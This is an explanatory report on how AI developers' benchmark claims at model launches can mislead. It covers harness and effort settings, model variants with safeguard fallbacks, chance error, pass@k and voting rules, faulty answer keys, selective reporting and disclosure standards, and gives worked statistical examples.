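# Benchmark claims at AI model launches: honest reporting, staff dissent and independent verification

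## What a benchmark score at a model launch is, and who checks it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. When a company releases a new model, it normally publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its predecessor and rivals. A launch claim is a statement like this that a developer makes about its own model's performance at release. Buyers, investors, journalists and governments rely on launch claims, although the developer has usually run the tests itself.

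Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The rows below come from a longer table of results on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable and Opus are Anthropic's models, GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's and Gemini 4 Carbon is Google's. The new model's column is in bold.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
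| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | **49.1%** (xhigh effort) | 42.8% | 41.1% (medium effort) | 45.5% | 32.4% (xhigh effort) |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | **51.4%** | 41.4% | 53.9% | 42.5% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | **74.6%** | 68.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 52.6% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | **76.3%** (Mythos 5.2) | 61% (GPT-6 Cyber) | – | 67.6% (without safeguards) | 61.7% (Mythos 5.1) |
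| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work), rubric | **66.1%** | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo | **1785** | 1569 | 1611 | 1800 | 1669 |

### What one cell stands for

Each cell in a benchmark table records how one variant of a model did in one harness, on one set of tasks, under one scoring rule. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the gap between competitors, so a row may not rank the models reliably.

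Anthropic releases its top model in two variants (differently trained or tuned versions). It explains the difference in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a released model's tests, limits and risks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the previous generation, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable's safeguards prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The 76.3% in the Fable 5.2 column is therefore a Mythos score. Anthropic labels it as one, but a subscriber who picks Fable 5.2 for security work will not get that performance, because the safeguards pass many such queries to a weaker model.

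The harness is the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, limits and scoring code, and it can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the moves. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, tested OpenAI's model in two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and relies on the model to carry forward its own notes. Astra scored 62.7% in it at maximum effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does. In a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. Effort also made a large difference in the standard harness, where Astra scored only 17.5% at the low setting.

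Scores on the same benchmark can come from different tasks. Anthropic notes that each lab's CyScenarioBench scores come from unique tasks, so the 15-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber is hardly evidence that one model is better. The scoring rule can also change which model ranks first. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 ranks first by rubric, a marking scheme, while Opus 5.5 ranks first by Elo, a rating that testers compute from head-to-head comparisons.

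Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark sometimes differ. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, whereas OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 64.6%. Partisanship can't be the reason, since Anthropic, a rival, gave the higher figure. A different effort setting, a different harness or chance could each explain the 3.5-point difference.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that the model, benchmark and score usually reported are not enough to interpret a result. They trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to its origin and find that the figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a particular version, MATH-500, as reported by one outside testing firm.

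### Who can measure a model, and who does

A first-party score is one that the model's developer measured and reported, and a third-party score comes from anyone else. A launch table can mix the two. OpenAI's table for Astra has a row for "Internal Database Migration Tasks", which outsiders cannot run, and another for the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests that the firm Artificial Analysis computes. The table lists Astra at 61.2 on the index, below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 65.7, although the same page introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the overall index and scored two points higher on a separate index for coding.

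Artificial Analysis also maintains a leaderboard, a running ranking of models on the same tests. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and found no gain in coding over GPT-6 Astra. Such rankings hold only within one version of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points in September on version 4.1.1 and about 57 in November on version 5.

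How much outsiders can test depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A closed model is available only through the developer's service or its licensed hosts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is available through ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and the clouds of Microsoft and Amazon. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates, based on benchmark scores, that in early December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

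Open weights also give outsiders less than open source does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can re-run such a model but can't search its training data for test questions. The weights also aren't always available at launch. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores and offered a hosted service immediately, and promised the full weights by July 27. Until then, outsiders could test the model only through the hosted service, as they would a closed model.

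### Who uses the numbers

Reuel and colleagues write that evaluation results are used to decide whether to deploy a model, to inform regulatory assessments and to support scientific claims. Customers often see a developer's own scores through another company. NVIDIA, for instance, lists Kimi K3 in its model catalogue with a table of "partner-reported" results and describes the testing data as undisclosed. Regulators and their advisers want to know who reported a result, and every policy specialist Reuel and colleagues interviewed raised this question.

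Journalists covering a launch have little time to check a company's claims. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) disclosed that OpenAI gave VentureBeat its launch materials for Astra in advance. The article appeared on launch day with the company's description of "the world's best computer use model". On the day GPT-5.2 was released, Fortune (2025) likewise reported OpenAI's claim that it beat all existing models by a substantial margin, alongside the growing pressure from Google and Anthropic. Such claims matter to investors, who want to know which company is ahead. Reporters can also scrutinize the claims, as The Next Web did in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which put the 62.7% next to the 99.9%.

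The developer's own managers also use benchmark scores. OpenAI uses test results to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. A wrong score can therefore mislead the people who decide how to release the model, as well as its buyers.

### Why the developer is often the only one to measure

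The developer has the model weeks or months before anyone else, so it measures first. High costs, private benchmarks and variants that only approved customers can use, such as Mythos, then keep others from measuring at all. ARC Prize's run of Astra on one benchmark, in the standard harness at maximum effort, cost about $26,000.

Safeguards also make independent testing harder. The newsletter article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards kept sending their test questions to a less capable model under the same name. On ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A tester with special access could switch the safeguards off, but would then be measuring a model that the public can't use. If the safeguards stay on, the score may become outdated because Anthropic can retune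 the system at any time. OpenAI, a competitor, had a similar problem and left Fable out of three science benchmarks because the model refused most of the questions.

These obstacles help explain why only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues collected.

### Five ways a score can mislead

The most innocent cause of a misleading score is honest error. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI's table lists 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for the newer Astra. A footnote attributes the 5.5% to a 300-turn limit in the benchmark and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits. A limit like this can exaggerate the newer model's lead without anyone intending it. Test logs are usually enough to reveal such an error, and rerunning the corrected test shows its size.

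When a developer uses favourable settings, the score is measured correctly but under conditions chosen to suit its model. OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at the top of its launch page and described the harness in a footnote. Its table compares that score with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the footnote mentions the special harness only for Astra. OpenAI defends the two changed settings by saying that they better match real-world use and do not target the benchmark. ARC Prize accepts that how a model performs with its provider's own harness is a legitimate question, and now reports both kinds of result. The problem seems to be the comparison with the other models rather than Astra's score itself. To show this kind of fault, an outsider needs to know the settings and have results for all the models under the same settings.

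A developer may test several variants, settings or benchmarks and publish only the best results. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate how the model will perform next time. OpenAI discloses one form of this selection, saying that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort levels in the more generous harness. Readers know that only because ARC Prize published the score at every level. Normally the developer holds the discarded results that would show the selection. Its intent may be anything from routine marketing to a wish to deceive.

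Training on the test is known as contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers, exact or reworded. It can happen by accident, when a developer collects web pages that contain the questions, or on purpose. Direct proof requires the training data. Outsiders mostly have to compare results on old and fresh questions, which gives suggestive evidence at best. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that exposure to historical flaws had affected the result, so it built a new set of 20 flaws from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored the 39.0% above. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could a harder test, and OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

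The usual protection is a held-out test set, whose questions the benchmark's owner hides from model developers so they cannot train on them. ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden datasets and has an academic panel to audit the process, though five AI labs also sponsor the benchmark's development. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that organisations outside the labs keep held-out sets under strict access controls.

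Invention means publishing a number that no test produced, or altering a real one. It's the only one of the five that must be intentional, and it needs the strongest evidence: missing or contradictory logs, or testimony from people who were there. An outsider's failure to reproduce the score is not enough, because any of the five could explain a lower number. Public accusations tend to mix several of these together, as in the 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4, where critics alleged both a specially chosen variant and training on test questions.

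### The stages of a launch claim

Each fault enters at a particular point in the life of a score, and different people are in a position to notice it there.

1. Measurement: engineers pick the variant, harness, effort and tasks, and run the test.
2. Selection: the developer decides which versions and which results go into the table.
3. Internal review: colleagues and managers check the figures, and staff who disagree can object.
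4. Publication: the company releases the table, the footnotes and the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.
5. Outside checking: testers, rivals and users run the model for themselves, as far as the developer's terms and their own budgets allow.
6. Correction: the developer amends the claim, or doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log for the purpose.

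## Measuring a score and reporting how it was obtained

Before publishing a score, engineers have to choose a model variant, a harness, a level of reasoning effort, a number of attempts, a scoring rule and a set of models to compare with. Anyone who wants to repeat the run needs to know all of these choices, but developers usually publish only some of them. Several public disputes over launch claims have been about a single setting that differed between two scores on the same chart.

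### The model variant

One name can cover several models. ARC Prize's *Results* has two entries for V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The September 2026 entry shows 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The October entry, with "1017" added to the name, shows 78.1%. Someone who tries to reproduce a score for "V4.1 Flash" without knowing the date could be off by about five points for that reason alone. One model can also have several names. When Reuel and colleagues compiled scores, their sources used "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" for what may be the same model.

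Safeguards are part of the variant too. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's launch page from July 2026, says in a footnote that the older Opus 4.8 took over on the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench whenever safety filters refused a task. Some of the answers behind the Opus 5 score may therefore come from Opus 4.8. Many customers get the same mixture, since Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 by default. Developers who use the API have to switch this fallback on, and approved security researchers get a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, so three people could each test "Opus 5" correctly but be testing three different systems.

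### The harness

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it reached this score only with a provider adapter, a harness that uses the memory features OpenAI built for its own models. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

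OpenAI had described the cause of such gaps in July, after the older GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

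Both of GPT-6.2's scores can be true because they measure different things. The 100% is the better guide to what customers will see in OpenAI's own products, where the model retains its earlier reasoning. Researchers who want to compare companies' models under the same conditions need the 70.3%. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with only its own visible notes. OpenAI responds that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning.

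The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It also describes an unresolved dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older programming interface that put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage against Claude. This seems to be a problem for any standard harness, because each company trains its models for its own software, so identical conditions can still suit one company's models better than another's.

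ARC Prize's results table lists scores from different harnesses in one column, much as OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra did. It shows 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 without naming the harness for either. The difference is 92 points in four months. The gain within the standard harness was still very large, at about 62 points, but about a third of the apparent progress came from the change of harness.

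Tools raise a similar problem. ARC Prize also ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

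To repeat a run, an outsider needs the harness, ideally as published code, or at least the prompts, tools, limits and rule for handling long conversations. Without these, a lower score in a re-run is weak evidence that the original was dishonest.

### Reasoning effort and token budget

More reasoning usually raises a model's score, so the effort setting can change how large its lead looks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1720 on the knowledge-work benchmark AA-Briefcase at maximum effort, 1693 at the next setting down and 1606 at "high". Claude Fable 5 scored 1574, so Opus 5 led by 146 points at maximum effort and by 32 at "high".

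More reasoning effort doesn't always mean a higher score or a higher cost. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. The run without reasoning cost nearly $50,000, almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but one plausible reason is that a model that understands a game early needs fewer moves to finish it. When a report doesn't state the effort setting, readers can't assume that it was a cheap one or that more effort would have raised the score.

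Sometimes a lack of time determines which effort settings are tested. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort only, because the testing window before launch was short. On ARC-AGI-2, where there was time to test both high and maximum effort, maximum effort scored about two points higher.

Each company also defines its own effort labels, so "high" at OpenAI and "high" at Anthropic may not mean the same amount of computation. A limit on tokens, turns, time or money per task is easier to compare. The label alone is enough to repeat a run on the same model, provided the company hasn't since changed what the label means.

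### Chance error

A benchmark is a sample from all the tasks that its makers could have written, so a score carries chance error. The standard error is the typical size of that error. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or ±3.5 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks, which is why small benchmarks are noisy. On OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws, where GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, the same calculation gives a margin of up to 21 points either way.

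A comparison between two models is subject to the error in both scores. If each scores around 80% on 500 tasks and nothing else is known, the gap must reach about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. But both models usually face the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task gives a more precise test. Suppose model A solves 30 tasks that B fails, and B solves 15 that A fails. A leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of ±2.6 points, so A is probably better on tasks of this kind. Outsiders need the result for every task to do this calculation, and a launch table gives only the totals.

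The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, although a model that solves 100 out of 100 tasks could well have a true rate of 97%. It also accounts only for chance in which tasks are in the benchmark and how the model answered them. Adding tasks does not reduce the error caused by a bad harness or a wrong answer key.

### One attempt, many attempts and votes

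Models often give different answers when asked the same thing twice, so the number of attempts also matters. A single-attempt score, which researchers write as pass@1, is the share of tasks the model solves on one try. Averaging over several tries estimates the same quantity with less noise from the model's randomness, but it can't make up for a small number of tasks. Anthropic averaged five attempts per task for Opus 5 on Frontier-Bench.

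Best-of-k, or pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a task half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four tries. The rule is reasonable for work where correct answers are easy to recognise, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. For other work, it assumes that the user always picks a correct answer when there is one.

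Converting a single-attempt score into a best-of-k score requires the results for each task. For example, two models might both score 50% on one attempt. If the first has an even chance of solving each task, its score rises to 94% with four attempts. If the second always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, its score stays at 50%.

Majority voting, often written cons@k for "consensus", takes k answers and submits the most common one. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a user could do the same at k times the cost. Voting helps when the model's most frequent answer is correct and hurts when it isn't.

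The strictest rule requires a model to succeed on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses one such rule to test reliability, and a model passes a family of prompts only if it succeeds 16 times in a row. A model that is right 95% of the time would pass a family only 44% of the time if its errors were independent.

The table shows how the same model scores under each rule over five independent tries. The voting column assumes a question with two possible answers.

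| Right on a single try | At least one of five right | Majority of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started a public argument by mixing these rules when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. Its chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, put two Grok 3 models above OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The top of the Grok bars came from a majority vote over 64 attempts, while the bar for o3-mini-high showed single attempts only. On single attempts, both Grok models were below it. OpenAI employees accused xAI of misleading people, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts in the past.

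xAI had mentioned the 64-way vote in its launch post, so the number itself was open to inspection. The fault was in ranking it against a number of another kind. Chance error deserved more attention than it got, too. The competition has 30 problems, so the 93.3% that xAI reported for Grok 3 means 28 correct answers, with a margin of about 9 points.

### The scoring rule

Even with the same questions, the answer format can hide or reveal a difference between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). OpenAI tested its o3 and o1 models on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with faulty laboratory procedures. Both models scored 59% when they had to pick one correct option. SecureBio, which made the test, later used its recommended format, in which the model has to identify every correct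 option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the o3 report would have seen no progress in a capability that matters for biosecurity, probably because scores in the easier format had reached their ceiling.

A percentage score on ARC-AGI-3 can mislead readers who guess what it measures. The score compares the number of moves a player needs with a human baseline, so a player who finishes a game but uses too many moves gets less than full marks. This is why ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. GPT-6.2's score of 70.3% is well above that average, but it looks poor if readers compare it with the 100% figure.

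A scoring rule also has to cover runs that end without an answer. *Humanity's First Exam* separates wrong answers from refusals, output limits and harness crashes, and treats only wrong answers as model errors, but its all-or-nothing rule counts all four against the model. Two developers with identical logs can publish quite different scores if one drops refusals from the total and the other counts them as failures.

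### Wrong answers in the answer key

Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a December study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of its questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, one that differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these disagreements, and the key was wrong in every one. An earlier expert review had already caught 34 of the errors, so 29 were new.

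The method misses many errors. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and for 51 of them, the models did not all disagree with the original key. With the 29 new errors, at least 114 keys were wrong, or about 2% of the questions. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore score about 98% against the original keys, and differences between models near that level mean very little.

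When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, but the models may also share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used this kind of agreement to look for errors in MMStar, a test of questions about images, with only three models. On 8.9% of the questions, every usable answer was the same and differed from the key. The paper calls these candidates for errors. Someone still has to check them, because when two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% by chance.

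Bad answer keys may distort a ranking less than feared. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys, and a second reviewer instructed to defend the keys rejected some of its objections, leaving 125 doubtful questions. Most were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer, and only 22 had a key that was plainly wrong. Removing all 125 raised the score of each of twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their order. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 that had tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart. Such errors undermine claims about an absolute score, such as "90% on medical questions", more than claims that one model is ahead by a wide margin.

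### The comparison models

A developer can run rival models itself or copy their scores from another source. Copying takes less work and is sometimes unavoidable, but the copied score may have been obtained with a different harness, effort level or number of attempts. If so, the gap between the scores in the table reflects differences in testing as well as any difference between the models.

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a November study of technical reports on open-weight models, found that developers commonly copy comparison scores from other reports. The study covers a random sample of 40 reports from 64 eligible ones. For 8 of the 40, the developers reran all their comparison models under one setup, as the French company Mistral did for its Mistral 7B. For 22, they took some or all comparison scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 reports included at least one third-party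 evaluation.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded every report for this study, and a third, xAI's Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quoted passages exist, but no human checked whether the models had interpreted them correctly. The two coders agreed fairly well on these items, so the counts are probably close, though a few reports could be in the wrong group. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which Türkoğlu describes as the least documented, so reporting on open-weight models as a whole may be worse than these figures suggest.

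A company can avoid the problem of rivals' settings by comparing a new model with its own previous one, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) praises that launch page as clear and specific but objects that nobody outside the company can check the comparison. Both models run on Anthropic's servers, under settings that customers can't see.

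Comparing scores from different task sets can also mislead. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, but it used the public games and its own harness, so the result was not directly comparable with the 30.2% that ARC Prize had just published for Claude Opus 5. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official results, so the choice of games alone raised its score by more than five points. OpenAI's post gave no score for Opus 5 in an equivalent setup.

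Comparisons with humans need the same care. For chemical and biological tests, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly equal to them on the other three. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so that comparison overstates the model's performance relative to theirs.

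### Charts

A chart can misrepresent correct scores. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, one of its bar charts showed a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup". Viewers noticed quickly because the numbers were printed on the bars.

The Frontier-Bench chart from the Claude Opus 5 launch in July 2026 could mislead in a less visible way. It plots scores against effort, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 surpasses all other models, including its own Fable 5. When safety filters blocked either model from a task, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic expects the cybersecurity filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. If they also intervened less often in this test, the Fable 5 line includes more answers from the weaker Opus 4.8, and part of Opus 5's lead comes from its looser filters. The comparison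 may still be right for a customer, who gets the filters along with the model. Anthropic discloses the fallback, the harness and the number of attempts in a footnote, which readers won't see if they have only a screenshot of the chart. The footnote doesn't include an error margin or how often the fallback occurred.

### How much of this reaches the public

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each result was reported with a few of the settings needed to repeat the test. For every test, they looked for the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, they also looked for the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

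At least one of these fields was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the third-party entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

Because 98.2% of all pairs had only one reporter, there was usually no second score for comparison. The study found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric. In 94 of those groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

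Volunteers and automatic importers collected the data behind these figures, so a setting that a developer disclosed in a footnote or a PDF may count as missing. Some developers fix the temperature of their reasoning models, so not reporting it does little harm in those cases. The 51.9% comes from a small and unusual group, since few models attract several testers. The threshold also ignores sampling error. On a benchmark of 100 questions, two honest runs of a model that scores 80% could differ by more than 5 points up to 38% of the time by chance. The study is good evidence that most published scores can't be repeated from the public record, but much weaker evidence that half of them are wrong.

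### A disclosure checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what to publish. McCaslin and colleagues developed this reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but most of it applies to other benchmarks. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a badly designed test could still pass. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

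Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025 and predated the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, they found at least one report that met the criterion in full or in part, though the account of any single test usually met far fewer. No report included a sample question, fully described how the testers prompted the model, or specified a result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

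Adapted to launch claims, with some additions from the cases above, the list asks a developer to publish:

- the exact model version and date, the safeguards active during the test, and any fallback model
- the harness and its version, including prompts, tools and the handling of long conversations
- the effort setting, and the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost
- the number of tasks, the attempts per task, and whether the score is a mean, a best-of-k or a vote
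- the scoring rule, the grader, and the treatment of refusals and crashed runs
- a margin of error, and known faults in the answer key
- the same details for every comparison model, or the source and date of a copied score
- the conditions under which people took the test, if there is a human baseline
- results under the other settings and for the other variants that the developer tried
- a sample task with the model's answer
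- who ran the test, and who outside the company has repeated it

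## Choosing which version and which result to publish

By launch, a developer usually has several candidate versions of its model and more test results than fit in a table. If it publishes the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if the developer ran every test honestly.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

If a developer tests several equally good variants, their scores will still differ by chance. The top variant owes its lead to luck and would probably score lower on a second test. If each score has a standard error of σ, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be too high by about 1.5σ with 10 variants and 2σ with 27.

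The table assumes a benchmark of 500 tasks and variants that all have a true score of 80%, so σ is 1.8 points.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if errors are independent | In points, if scores correlate at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The last column is more realistic for a fixed benchmark, because variants of one model answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together, so it gives no variant an advantage over the others. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in 12 families of sibling models. The family averages ranged from 0.66 to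 0.86, and the lowest correlation between any pair was 0.565. They calculate that 27 variants call for the same caution as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike the variants are.

Testing one variant repeatedly and publishing the best run has a similar effect. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) tested a range of models on the same hundred or so everyday tasks every day for two weeks in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 kept swapping places at the top, so anyone who could choose which day's results to publish could often have chosen which model came first.

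The top score in a ranking tends to be partly luck, even when every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, when it had 173 entries, two of them tied for first at 79.2%. They drew 5,000 random samples of its tasks, re-ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score in a sample exceeded its score on the full set. Scaled to the full benchmark, the excess was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. As a check, they picked the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and by 0.73 after their correction for luck.

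Many published leads are too small to mean much, even if nobody hid any results. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models, failed an ordinary significance test. The top model's lead passed, and it would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants if their scores correlate at 0.56 or more. That limit falls to 8 when the calculation allows for uncertainty in its other inputs.

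### When the variants really differ

A developer's variants are rarely equally good. If their true scores differ by a typical amount τ, the best of N will appear to beat the average variant by c√(σ² + τ²), where c is the multiplier in the table (1.54 for 10 variants, 2.00 for 27). A share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that gain is real, and the rest is luck. When true differences and chance errors are the same size, about half the gain should remain on a retest.

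A variant's real advantage may hold only on the test used to select it. For example, a variant tuned to give long, friendly answers can please human judges but be no better at mathematics, or slightly worse. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place on the leaderboard LMArena, while the public got a different version.

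### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

LMArena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then fits a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published ratings are these strengths on a logarithmic scale. In terms of ratings R, the formula becomes

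P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Only the difference between two ratings matters. A model 20 points ahead of another should win about 53% of the votes between them, and a model 100 points ahead about 64%. Two models that have never met can still be compared if they have faced a common opponent or are linked by a chain of matchups between other models.

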